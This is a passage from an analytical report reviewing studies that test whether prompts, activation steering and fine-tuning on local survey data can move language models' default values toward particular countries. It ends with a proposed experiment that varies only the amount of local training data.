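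Among the cases Tao and colleagues describe, Jordan gained the most from the prompt, with GPT-4o's distance from it falling from 4.10 to 0.36. But the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48. Some losses like these are to be expected, because if the prompt replaces the model's default with a guess that is typically about 1.6 away from the truth, countries that started closer than that will tend to lose. This doesn't explain Taiwan, where the distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94. If Taiwan's government had used this prompt on GPT-4o instead of training its own model, the prompt would have made the match worse.

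*The American Ghost in the Machine* repeated the exercise with newer models and a different questionnaire, based on psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Most of the eight models were closest to the United States by default, and seven moved closer to the intended culture when the prompt named it. The models had trouble with Japan and China, although two came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

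### Four ways to mention a country

A prompt can mention a country in several ways, and their effects differ. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts on 101 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), in 13 language-country combinations. One contained only the translated question. For Egypt, another had the user say "I am from Egypt", a third told the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, and the fourth asked how it thought someone from Egypt would answer.

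They compared each answer with the one the same model gave in English when the prompt didn't mention a country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to the human ones, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

| Model | Translation only | User is from the country | Model answers as someone from it | Model predicts someone's answer |
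|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

These gains are modest. Even the best prompt reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. But the distance couldn't have reached zero, because the study's 21,008 responses amount to one answer per model, question, country and prompt, and a single answer can't match a population that disagrees. In the invented example used earlier to explain the Wasserstein distance, the best possible single answer was still 0.23 from the human ones. GPT-5.4's 0.270 may therefore be closer to the minimum than it looks.

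Prediction worked best for three of the four models. Gemini's result is less certain than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the prediction questions, with many refusals in Arabic.

The prompts helped most with countries, such as Jordan, Egypt and India, that differ from the English-speaking world in several obvious ways. They did little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the necessary adjustments were smaller. They moved Qwen's answers away from all three, making about 40 per cent worse and improving only a quarter.

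Religion was the easiest subject for every model. Trust in institutions was much harder, as were several questions about elections and corruption. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, visible differences between countries better than subtler ones. A demonstration about religion could therefore mislead a government, since the same prompt may not improve answers about courts or parliament.

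They also tested three smaller models made for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None gained as much from the prediction prompt as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. On the Arabic questions, GPT-5.4 improved by 0.114, while Jais got worse by 0.022. But these numbers measure improvement over each model's own English default. A model whose answers already matched local values would have little room to improve, so a small gain doesn't show that it is further from its country's values than GPT-5.4 is. The local models are also much smaller than the large commercial ones, which probably makes them worse at following such prompts.

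### Asking in the local language

Simply prompting in the local language would be the most convenient method, because citizens already write in it. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, this barely helped Gemini and made the other three models slightly worse. But *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) found that switching from English to the local language improved the match in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. These covered eight models and ten countries, with and without a country persona and examples of survey results.

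The improvements were consistent but not large. Switching the prompt to Chinese, without naming a country, raised the models' average match with China from 0.812 to 0.837, where 1 is perfect. Telling them in English to answer as a Chinese person had almost the same effect, and doing both raised the score to 0.859. The results for Germany were similar.

Wedgwood and colleagues asked the models for one answer, whereas Liu and colleagues (not the team that trained the partisan copies of Llama) asked for the percentage choosing each option. A request for percentages sounds like a question about a population, so making it in Chinese might lead the model to estimate the answers of China's population. The result would then be closer to a prediction than to a value default, which would help explain why language worked better here. The studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation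 is a guess.

A model's weak grasp of a language can cancel any benefit of prompting in it. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3 matched Chinese values less well when prompted in Chinese than in English, which they attribute to its limited Chinese. In Liu and colleagues' study, the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did slightly better in Chinese. Language is also a poor guide to nationality when many countries share it, since a question in Spanish could come from Spain, Peru or the United States.

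### Survey answers as examples

If a model doesn't know enough about a country, the prompt can supply some of the missing information. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) placed five survey answers from a country before each new question. The model had to fill a gap with one of two words, such as "agree" or "disagree". They drew ten responses to each question and counted an improvement when more of the responses matched the country's majority.

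With American answers and English questions, Llama 3 8B initially gave imperfect responses to 117 of 237 questions. The examples improved 73 per cent of these, left 9 per cent unchanged and made 18 per cent worse. Choosing the examples worded most like the new question worked best. The method also worked in other languages. In Romanian, it improved 76 per cent of Llama 3's imperfect answers. For the multilingual model BLOOMz, it improved only 51 per cent in English but 69 per cent in Greek.

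This can work without much knowledge of a country. In one case, the example answers denied that immigration increases crime or causes social conflict, and the model then denied that it increases terrorism. The model only had to have learned that people who hold the first two opinions usually hold the third. In terms of the toy model, the examples were evidence about which persona was answering. But some questions are so similar that the model could also have succeeded by copying. When Choenni and Shutova asked for explanations, a few of them described the pattern as agreeing whenever the earlier statements agreed.

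Strong models may need the examples less. In Liu and colleagues' study, adding five real survey distributions to an English persona prompt raised the average match with China from 0.836 to 0.860, but raised GPT-5's match only from 0.895 to 0.900. For Germany, the examples slightly lowered the average with an English prompt but raised it from 0.877 to 0.890 when the whole prompt was in German.

Another drawback of scoring by the majority answer is that a model that gives the majority's view every time gets a perfect score, even if the country is split 55 to 45. Choenni and Shutova acknowledge this and suggest that a model should perhaps be less certain where people are divided. They also note that users rarely ask survey questions, so it is unclear whether such examples would affect ordinary conversations, where values come up indirectly.

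### Pushing a model across the cultural map

Activation steering doesn't require the model to follow an instruction. Dang and colleagues used it to move three small assistants along the two axes of the cultural map. The basic technique is the same as for the persona vectors for evil and humour. They built the steering directions from their two-option workplace, family and legal dilemmas.

For each axis, the researchers ran the model on every dilemma with one option attached and then with the other, for example the secular and the traditional one. The steering direction was the average difference between the two sets of activations, and it contained no information about any country. They multiplied this direction by a strength α and added it to the model's activations while it answered new dilemmas. In the example, a positive α pushes the model towards secular values and a negative α towards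 traditional ones. They steered at the four layers where this had the strongest and most consistent effect, and chose the α that brought the model closest to the target country's real position. Raising α beyond about 0.5 or 0.6 hardly moved the model further.

They tried to match Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam with prompts alone and with prompts plus steering. A short prompt named the country, and a longer one described a fictional citizen using the country's average answers to the ten survey questions. The table gives the remaining distance from India and Vietnam on the map.

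| Model and country | Default | Country named | Detailed profile | Profile plus steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, India | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, India | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3 4B, India | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Vietnam | 3.05 | 2.95 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Vietnam | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.53 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3 4B, Vietnam | 2.97 | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.30 |

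Naming the country in the prompt barely helped these small models, with a statistically significant improvement in only one of the 12 combinations of model and country, Gemma with Denmark. Steering brought Qwen close to the values of all four countries but moved Llama much less. For Gemma, combining steering with the detailed profile matched both Vietnam and Denmark less closely than the profile alone.

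These distances make the combined method look somewhat better than it is, because both the profile and the choice of α used the target country's survey results. The profiles also look wrong in places, possibly because someone read the happiness scale backwards. They describe the typical Dane as "not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "not at all happy", although both countries usually report high happiness in surveys.

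Steering also reduced general ability. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma's accuracy fell from 61 to 54 per cent with the profile and steering together, and Qwen's fell from 73 to 70 per cent. Much of Gemma's loss came from the profile, since the prompt alone lowered its accuracy to 56 per cent.

### Why one push moves both axes

Dang and colleagues could not move a model along one axis without also moving it along the other. They measured this with an entanglement ratio, the size of the unintended movement divided by that of the intended one. With steering alone, the ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding the profile lowered the ratio to 0.53 for Llama but lowered it only slightly for the others.

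Their explanation is that the two kinds of values also go together among people. Across countries, positions on the two axes correlate at 0.474, so a model trained on human text could easily learn to represent them together. This is plausible, but the ratio and the correlation measure different things, and agreement between them wouldn't establish the cause. The dilemmas might contribute too. If the secular option and the self-expressive option both tend to sound modern or liberal, the two directions could largely capture that shared quality.

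The entanglement matters for countries that combine values in a less common way. Several formerly communist countries, for example, are fairly secular on the map but put little weight on self-expression. Suppose that every push along one axis also moves the model 0.8 times as far along the other, in the same direction. Moving the model by 1 point on the first axis and 0 on the second would then take a push of about 2.8 on the first and −2.2 on the second. Small changes in position need large pushes because the two pushes mostly cancel out. Since the effect of steering levels off, the model may never reach the target position.

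### Prompting and training on the same model

Testing whether training adds anything to a good prompt requires comparing the two approaches on the same model, as Xu and colleagues did with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. Their training method, CultureSPA, uses no survey answers. They had Llama write about 13,000 new questions modelled on the WVS, then answer each one without a cultural prompt and again as a person from each of 18 countries. Where naming the country changed the answer, they kept the new answer as a training example. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting 62,127 examples with LoRA.

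Their score compares the model's answers with each country's most common answers, where 100 is a perfect match. Averaged over the 18 countries, Llama scored 62.29 without a cultural prompt, 66.22 with one, and 68.01 after fine-tuning. The prompt accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

The last figure comes from a variant trained on 77,086 examples. The prompt used to generate their answers also told Llama to consider how the country relates to other cultures. Fine-tuning on answers generated without that instruction gave a score of 67.29. The original model scored 67.50 without any training when Xu and colleagues added the instruction to its prompt. With survey answers also included in the prompt as examples, the model scored 67.66 before training and up to 69.11 after it. Training helped a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model more, raising its score with the ordinary cultural prompt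 from 61.7 to 65.8.

These results support the view that training can select values a model already has. Llama improved by learning from its own answers, so the training gave it no outside information about any country. But training on answers that stayed the same when the country was named worsened its match with Asian and African countries, presumably because those answers contained more of Llama's default.

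But CultureSPA doesn't show that fine-tuning gave Llama a local default. The paper named the country in the training prompts and again when measuring the score of 68.01. The model got better at answering as a Kenyan or a Ukrainian when told to, which is an improvement in steerability. A national team would want to know what the fine-tuned model answers when the prompt names no country, which none of these three scores measures.

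*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. It turned the dominant answers to 62 WVS questions into statements of each country's norms. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's replies +1 for supporting a relevant norm, −1 for contradicting one and 0 for avoiding the issue. The study also tested survey statements as examples in the prompt and a trained soft prompt.

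The table averages their results for nine countries. Hofstede's questionnaire is a useful second test because the norms didn't come from it.

| Method | Match with the WVS (higher is better) | Distance on Hofstede's questionnaire (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5 | 246 |
| Survey statements in the prompt | 75.1 | 269 |
| Trained soft prompt | 74.6 | 183 |
| SFT, one model per country | 75.9 | 164 |
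| CultureRL, one model per country | 79.5 | 120 |
| SFT, one model for all countries | 79.5 | 135 |
| CultureRL, one model for all countries | 82.8 | 118 |

Including survey statements in the prompt improved the match with the survey they came from but worsened the match with the other survey. This is a reason for caution about Choenni and Shutova's method, although a model with 3 billion parameters may be bad at learning from examples. Both kinds of training improved the match with both surveys. The models trained for all nine countries did well, but a single model can give different answers for Iraq and Germany only if the prompt indicates the country. Their results therefore can't show nine separate changes in the default answers.

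SFT and reinforcement learning differed more in open-ended replies. Asked whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care, the Iraqi CultureRL model replied that they should, because family is very important in Iraq. The Iraqi SFT model listed considerations on both sides, even though it chose the dominant Iraqi answers on related survey questions. GPT-4o preferred CultureRL's replies for most countries, but it judged them against each country's WVS norms, which the training had also rewarded. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's rewards agreed with human labels on 81 per cent of 101 replies, so roughly one reward in five may have been wrong.

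### When a prompt works, and when it fails

If naming a country is enough to make a model give that country's answers, the model already had most of the information it needed. That fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for the subjects where it happens, which seem to include religion in Jordan. Survey examples and fitted steering are weaker evidence, because the researcher supplies part of the answer. For instance, steering brought Qwen within 0.30 of Vietnam, but the steering was fitted to Vietnam's position on the map, so the model may have had very little information about Vietnamese values.

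Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or post-training may keep it from speaking as anyone except the assistant. Wedgwood and colleagues' prompts help somewhat to separate these explanations, since predicting what an Egyptian would say doesn't require the model to adopt the opinion. GPT-5.4 gained more than twice as much from prediction as from role-play, so it apparently had knowledge that it didn't use in role-play. On trust in institutions, even prediction often failed, which suggests missing knowledge. Neither explanation is certain, because a prediction can also fail when the model relies on a stereotype.

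It is also unclear why Llama resists steering. Dang and colleagues call the model rigid, but they didn't compare it with its base version, so they can't say whether post-training made it rigid. The directions they extracted may also have been poor ones for Llama. If the same steering easily shifted the base model, that would be good evidence that post-training was responsible.

Whether a prompt can replace fine-tuning depends partly on who writes it. A citizen who doesn't mention a country still gets the model's default. Mentioning it may not help much either, as GPT-5.4 moved only 0.007 closer when the user said where they were from. But a ministry that runs its own chat service can put a hidden instruction before every conversation. It could also apply a steering direction to every reply. Either would change the default that the service's users get, without any training.

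Prompting is probably worth trying before paying for fine-tuning, since the ministry can test an instruction in a day and correct it just as fast. But most of these studies instruct the model to imitate an average citizen, and the ministry would need a different instruction, because a person asking for advice about a divorce wants an adviser who understands local expectations. The instruction also has to keep working over a long conversation, where prompted base models did much worse than fine-tuned ones in the tests of URIAL. It also applies only within the service, so anyone who downloads an open national model such as PLLuM and runs it without the instruction gets whatever default is in the weights.

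## How much local data does it take to move the default?

Using pairs of conflicting responses, Bhatia and colleagues found that fewer than 10,000 examples can be enough to reverse a model's default on a single topic. Those pairs didn't represent any country's opinions. Studies that train on a country's own answers have used from 550 to several hundred thousand examples, and some of the models ended up further from local opinion than before. Most of these studies name the country or group when they test the model, so they measure how well it imitates those people rather than how it answers by default.

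### Examples, tokens and changed parameters

A team can measure the amount of local training in examples, tokens or changed parameters. The number of examples matters most when people have to write them, and the number of tokens largely determines the computing cost. The number of changed parameters limits how much of the model the training can alter.

These measures can describe the same data very differently. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) started from 73,068 Sri Lankan news reports containing 15.19 million tokens, or about 208 tokens each. LIMA's examples averaged about 750 tokens, so the same amount of text would make only about 20,000 of them. If each of the 73,068 examples were instead a survey question with a single number as its answer, and the loss counted only the answer, the model would learn to predict only about 73,000 tokens. PLLuM's continued pretraining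 used 150 billion tokens, equal to about 720 million news reports of the length in *LKValues*.

Neither count determines how many parameters change. The rank-16 LoRA correction described earlier has 131,072 adjustable numbers for one large matrix, so a model with 50 layers and two such corrections per layer would have 13.1 million, whether it trained on ten news reports or all 73,068. Full fine-tuning of an 11-billion-parameter model on the same reports could change all 11 billion parameters.

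Repetition further complicates the comparison, because three passes over 1,000 examples take as many training steps as one pass over 3,000 but include only a third as many distinct examples.

### A thousand survey answers

In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele tested a very small amount of local data on three assistants, Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), the Polish model Bielik (11 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 billion). Each model answered as a member of each of 63 groups of Chinese, Slovak and American people, defined by sex, age and education. The only question was how important God is in the person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10.

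The table gives the average normalised Wasserstein distance between the models' answers before any fine-tuning and the real groups' answers. Slovakia stands in for Poland.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to its home country, and Qwen was further from the Chinese groups than any other model was from any country. About half of Chinese respondents chose 1, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 on their behalf. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that post-training taught it to avoid answers that might sound dismissive of religion. That is plausible, but they didn't test Qwen's base version.

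They say the other two models have low distances for China because so many Chinese respondents give the same answer, which makes their opinions easier to match. They also say Gemma answered 7 for nearly every group, which doesn't fit the table. The Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the gap between two averages, and the Chinese average was 2.8. A model that always answered 7 would therefore have a distance of at least about 0.47, not 0.199. Gemma must have given much lower answers for the Chinese groups, so it distinguished between countries better than the paper suggests.

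The researchers fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen on the five groups that each model matched worst, all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They left Gemma out because the software they ran it on didn't give them access to its weights. The training examples, 1,180 for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, were these groups' most common answers to survey questions unrelated to religion, so neither model could improve on the question about God by memorising the answer. Training with LoRA took under 14 minutes for Bielik and 5 minutes for Qwen on a single graphics processor.

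Bielik moved closer to all five American groups. Its average distance from them fell from 0.342 to 0.284, and the average improvement was 16.8 per cent. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that it had learned something about these Americans that carried over to religion.

Their other results make this doubtful. Bielik's answers improved for six of the 12 American groups that weren't in the training data and got worse for the other six. They also improved for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups, although Bielik had trained on no Slovak answers. For 20 of the 23 Chinese groups they got worse, by an average of 50 per cent. One would expect this if Bielik had started giving higher numbers for everyone, because Slovaks and Americans rate the importance of God much higher than Chinese people do. The five groups Bielik matched least closely were all American before training, and were all Chinese people aged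 50 or over afterwards. The average distance across all 63 groups rose by about 0.01.

Qwen moved further from four of its five Chinese target groups, and its distance from the fifth hardly changed. The average distance rose by 13.9 per cent, although the increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen also moved further from most of the other Chinese groups, but closer to 15 of the 17 American groups.

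Both models seem to have moved towards higher numbers, even though one had trained on American answers and the other on Chinese ones. The models may have learned a new way of using number scales and very little about either country. Czolgowski and Iyasele think it more likely that Qwen was too small, or too strongly shaped by its earlier post-training, to absorb the Chinese answers. Training a copy of each model on the same questions with shuffled answers would help to decide between these explanations.

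The prompts always described a person, so all of these answers were imitations. No one has tested whether a thousand survey answers would change Bielik's own default.

### Fifty opinions in many wordings

An older study, *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), used even less local opinion data. It took 50 questions from the World Values Survey on subjects such as migration, religion and politics. It defined nine cultures by language and averaged each culture's answers from one or two countries, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic.

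Fifty examples are very few for fine-tuning, so the researchers used them to generate more. GPT-4 reworded each question in five ways, and synonyms then turned each rewording into two versions, which gave 500 new questions with the same 50 answers. Fifty people compared a sample with the originals and rated the similarity of meaning at 4.6 out of 5. The method could still change a question's meaning. In one published example, the goal of making one's parents proud became bringing "vanity" to them.

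Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on this data cost about six dollars per culture. The models scored on average 8.1 per cent higher than GPT-3.5 across 59 test sets, which put them roughly level with GPT-4. Llama 2 70B gained only 2.2 per cent. Most of the tests asked whether a text was offensive, hateful, biased or spam. Cultural knowledge can help with such judgements, but a model could improve at them without changing its position on divorce or authority.

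A smaller test comes closer to measuring values. Li and colleagues asked the models 65 open questions on the survey's subjects, and Google's Gemini Pro judged the fine-tuned models' answers better than GPT-3.5's for eight of the nine cultures. GPT-3.5 tended to discuss several points of view and call for respect, whereas the fine-tuned models gave clear opinions. Part of the change could therefore be that fine-tuning removed a habit of staying neutral, the reverse of what happened when Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama on GPT-3.5's conversations. The prompts also told each model that it was, for example, an Arabic chatbot, so these answers weren't purely the models' defaults either.

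Li and colleagues compared training sets with 0, 100, 500 and 1,000 reworded questions added to the original 50. Performance on most tasks improved up to 500, then fell on all of them at 1,000. They attribute the drop to overfitting.

But all four training sets contained the same 50 opinions for each culture. If every question had four options, 50 answers would hold at most 100 bits of information, however many times GPT-4 reworded the questions. The experiment is useful for deciding how many paraphrases to write, but we can't tell from it how many opinions a model needs. Repeating the same opinions may also be why the curve turned down so early. In the maths experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, each additional example was a new problem, and accuracy kept rising roughly as a power law.

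### Sri Lankan values in 290,000 examples

At the other end of the scale, Muthugala and colleagues ran their own online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English. It had 205 respondents, well short of the 385 they had aimed for. Of the 51 candidate values in the survey, they kept the 40 that more than half of the respondents endorsed, such as respect for elders, hospitality and modesty.

Some of the survey results are hard to believe. Only 8 per cent of respondents endorsed opposition to corruption, 11 per cent endorsed democracy and 32 per cent endorsed peace. These low figures probably reflect how the survey asked about the values more than what Sri Lankans think of them. Peace missed the list of 40 because of its low score, but one of the team's published test questions is still labelled "peace".

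The team used GPT-5 mini to sort the news reports by value and turn 46,717 of them into about 150,000 short English training examples, each describing a situation and explaining how it supports a Sri Lankan value. They then translated the examples into Sinhala with Google Translate. After setting some aside for testing, they had 120,000 English examples and their 120,000 Sinhala translations. They added 50,000 general Sinhala instructions to preserve the models' other skills, for a total of 290,000 examples.

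The test has 1,000 questions in both languages. Each has two statements, and the model must choose one, both or neither. One question asks how to deal peacefully with a colleague who is spreading false rumours. The options are to spread a false rumour about him or to talk to him calmly in private.

The table shows accuracy before and after training. The last column leaves out invalid answers, assuming that the overall scores count them as wrong.

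| Model and method | Accuracy | Invalid answers | Accuracy among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, full fine-tuning | 61.0% → 86.3% | 18.2% → 0% | 74.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 61.0% → 79.0% | 18.2% → 0.7% | 74.6% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 64.5% → 73.6% | 13.8% → 1.2% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 73.4% → 56.9% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 73.5% → 57.0% |

When only valid answers are counted, the larger Qwen model's gain disappears, so it may have learned only to answer in the required format. The smaller model keeps about half of its gain with full fine-tuning and just over a quarter with LoRA. These corrected figures are rough, because the questions that produced invalid answers may have been harder than the rest.

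Even the remaining improvement can't be credited to the value examples. The 50,000 general instructions could have improved the models' Sinhala, and so could the amount of Sinhala in the translated examples. Muthugala and colleagues report results only for the full mixture. Training one copy on only the value examples and another on only the general instructions would have let them estimate the effect of each.

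In both languages, Aya, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, got worse at choosing between two statements, with Sinhala accuracy falling from 65.5 to 40.8 per cent. But it had evidently learned from the data, because it wrote the best English explanations when the team tested it on the kind of task it had trained on. The team suspects that Aya needed different training settings.

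The two versions of Qwen3.5 4B were trained on the same examples but differ in how many parameters were changed. Full fine-tuning did better overall and in English (92.5 per cent against 73.9), whereas LoRA did better in Sinhala (84.1 against 80.1). However, the LoRA version also used a learning rate ten times as high and packed several examples into each training sequence, so the number of changed parameters may not explain these differences.

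The test may also measure little that is specific to Sri Lanka. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3 per cent without this training. Telling models to judge by Sri Lankan customs instead of universal values made less difference than the language of the question. Muthugala and colleagues accept that many of the 40 values are common to most societies. A model could therefore do very well by recognising behaviour that would be considerate anywhere, and still not answer as Sri Lankans would on questions where they and Americans disagree.

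### Different data at the same dose

Two datasets with the same number of examples can have different effects. In *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied which properties of a dataset predict cultural performance. They collected 9 to 13 datasets in each of three languages (Arabic, Chinese and Japanese), including exam questions, news and social media posts. They calculated ten measures for each dataset, such as vocabulary size, how often phrases repeat, and how similar the examples are in meaning.

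The team used principal component analysis, the method behind the cultural map, to reduce the ten measures to three scores for each dataset. The scores were made up differently in each language, but they roughly represent similarity of meaning, surface variety, and richness of vocabulary and style. The team then fine-tuned small versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek on up to 30,000 examples from each dataset and tested the models on cultural knowledge, values and norms.

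Many of the correlations were strong, but they differed from model to model. For example, Mistral tended to do worse on a test based on the World Values Survey when the Arabic dataset scored higher for similarity of meaning (a correlation of −0.77). On a different test of Arabic values, DeepSeek's results correlated more with surface variety (0.78).

With only nine Arabic datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The team calculated more than a hundred correlations for Arabic alone, so around five or six would pass that threshold by chance.

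Masoud and colleagues therefore ran a better test, though only in Arabic. From each of several datasets, they drew sets of about 2,000 examples that were high or low on one of the scores, plus a random set of the same size. They trained the models on each set separately with identical settings, so only the content of the examples changed.

Examples with a rich vocabulary and varied style beat the random set for all three models. The other two scores gave inconsistent results across models. Examples with high similarity of meaning helped Llama slightly but made Mistral and DeepSeek worse. Choosing examples for high or low surface variety made Llama and Mistral worse, but low variety helped DeepSeek.

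These results average tests of knowledge, values and norms together, so a richer vocabulary could have improved the models' knowledge of Arab culture without moving their values. The results therefore don't fully justify a national team collecting text from many human writers instead of having one model fill in a template, as in the Sri Lankan dataset.

### The doses side by side

The table lists these results, some results from earlier sections, and the training volumes of two national derivatives. The last column shows whether the model was told which country, culture or group to represent.

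| Study or developer | Dose | Method | Model | Measure | Effect | Named in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 550 examples with 50 opinions | SFT | GPT-3.5 | Mostly detecting offensive text | 8.1% higher | Yes |
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | 1,180 examples | LoRA | Bielik 11B | Distance from five American groups | 16.8% lower | Yes |
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | 1,003 examples | LoRA | Qwen3 4B | Distance from five Chinese groups | 13.9% higher | Yes |
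| Bhatia and colleagues | 9,453 pairs | DPO | Llama 3 3B | Share of answers supporting abortion | Up by 0.84 | No |
| Xu and colleagues | 62,127 examples | LoRA | Llama 3 8B | Match with 18 countries | 66.2 → 67.3 | Yes |
| *The Limits of Simulated Societies* | 100,000 pairs | DPO | Tulu 3 70B | Exact matches with survey answers | 49.7% → 57.9% | Yes |
| Muthugala and colleagues | 290,000 examples | Full SFT | Qwen3.5 4B | Choice between statements | 61.0% → 86.3% | In half the tests |
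| AI Singapore | Over 100 billion tokens | "Advanced post-training" | Earlier Qwen-based SEA-LION | Values | Unknown | – |
| PLLuM team | About 150 billion tokens | Continued pretraining | PLLuM | Values | Unknown | – |

Larger amounts of data don't go with larger effects in the table, but the measures differ too much for any trend to mean much. Only the row from Bhatia and colleagues measures a default, and they deliberately used pairs that took opposite sides. Such pairs are probably the most efficient kind of data for changing a position, because ordinary local text expresses opinions only occasionally and its writers often disagree.

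The two national programmes used far more text than any of the experiments. Most of it presumably taught the models language and facts, so these volumes aren't an estimate of how much text it takes to change values. PLLuM also used about 100,000 instruction pairs and its annotators' judgements. Even if a survey found that PLLuM's defaults differ from those of its Mistral base, researchers would need to train further versions, each without one of these kinds of data, to find out which was responsible for the difference.

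### How to vary only the dose

None of these studies varies only the amount of local opinion data and then measures the model's default. Li and colleagues came closest, but they varied the number of paraphrases. *ACE-Align* (2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B on the World Values Survey, tests it on a different international survey and also examines low-resource conditions. But it describes a person in the prompt, so it measures how well the model imitates that person rather than its default.

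A cleaner experiment could start with 10,000 answers to value questions, written by people from one country. Researchers would train separate copies of a model on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and all 10,000 answers, padding each smaller set to 10,000 with examples of similar length that express no values, such as help with spreadsheets. All the copies would then have the same number of examples, training steps and adjustable parameters, and roughly the same number of tokens.

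The researchers should repeat the series with a second country's answers to the same questions. If Polish and Indonesian answers moved the model in the same direction, as American and Chinese answers seem to have done with Bielik and Qwen, the cause would more likely be a change in how the model answers questions than a change in its values. Each amount of data would also need several runs with different random samples, because a set of 30 examples could easily be unrepresentative.

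The test questions would be in the local language and wouldn't mention the country. They should cover subjects inside and outside the training data. The researchers should report how far the answers are from local opinion, and also how much the answers vary and what share are invalid.

The shape of the resulting curve would help distinguish selection from rewriting. In the toy model with two personas, three examples lowered the default from 0.75 to 0.39. After five it would be 0.31, close to its minimum. Rewriting should take more data, so the curve would level off later. Real training would be slower and less tidy, but a government could still use the point where the curve levels off to estimate how many answers to commission.

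The computing would be cheap. The experiment needs five training runs for each of six doses in each of two countries, plus five runs with no local answers, for a total of 65. At Bielik's training speed, each run would take about two hours, so a single graphics processor could finish them all in a little over five days. Longer answers would increase the training time, but the main cost would be paying people in the two countries to write 20,000 answers.

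## Do locally trained models hold local values beyond their training data?

A national team can write examples about divorce, the Church and military rule, but citizens will ask about thousands of subjects that no example covers. To find out whether local training affects a model's answers on those subjects, researchers train it on one kind of material about values and test it on something else. The test may be close to the training, such as new questions from the same survey, or further away, such as a different task or language. The earlier tests were close to the training. Bielik was tested on a survey question it had not been trained on, and the Sri Lankan models were tested on the same 40 values used in their training.

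Local training has carried over only weakly to tests further from the training data. Training on survey answers taught models little that was specific to a culture, and most national models derived from foreign ones did no better than the originals on questions about their own country. However, many of these tests measure knowledge or imitation, so they are weak evidence about the values a model expresses by default.

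### From survey answers to offensive posts

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained models on World Values Survey (WVS) answers from ten cultures and then had them judge whether texts were offensive. They followed the method of CultureLLM, which reworded 50 opinions per culture into many questions. Each culture got its own LoRA adapter, so they could, for example, test a model with the Korean adapter on Korean posts. They used 68,607 test texts and scored the models by F1, which combines the share of offensive texts a model catches with the share of texts it flags that are actually offensive.

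Survey training raised the score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, with large gains in Arabic and Korean, but lowered the instruction-tuned version's score from 30.0 to 28.0.

Adilazuarda and colleagues think the base model mainly got better at following instructions, because its share of invalid answers fell from 20.1 to 14.7 per cent. A rough correction for invalid answers, like the one used for the Sri Lankan results, leaves about 2 points of the model's 3.4-point gain. The same correction makes the instruction-tuned model's result look worse. Its score fell even though its share of invalid answers dropped from 21.2 to 10.8 per cent, so its valid answers had probably become less accurate.

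That loss may be less general than it looks. More than half of it came from Spanish, where the score dropped from 39.1 to 25.9, and four of the ten cultures improved slightly. Elsewhere the paper reports an average of 29.6 for the instruction-tuned model after training, which would make the loss negligible.

Swapping the adapters is a better way to find out whether a model has learned about one culture in particular. If the Korean adapter contains something Korean, it should do better on Korean posts than the Greek adapter does. Adilazuarda and colleagues measure this with a score they call C-DIST:

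C-DIST = average over all cultures of (score of the culture's own adapter ÷ best score of any adapter on that culture)

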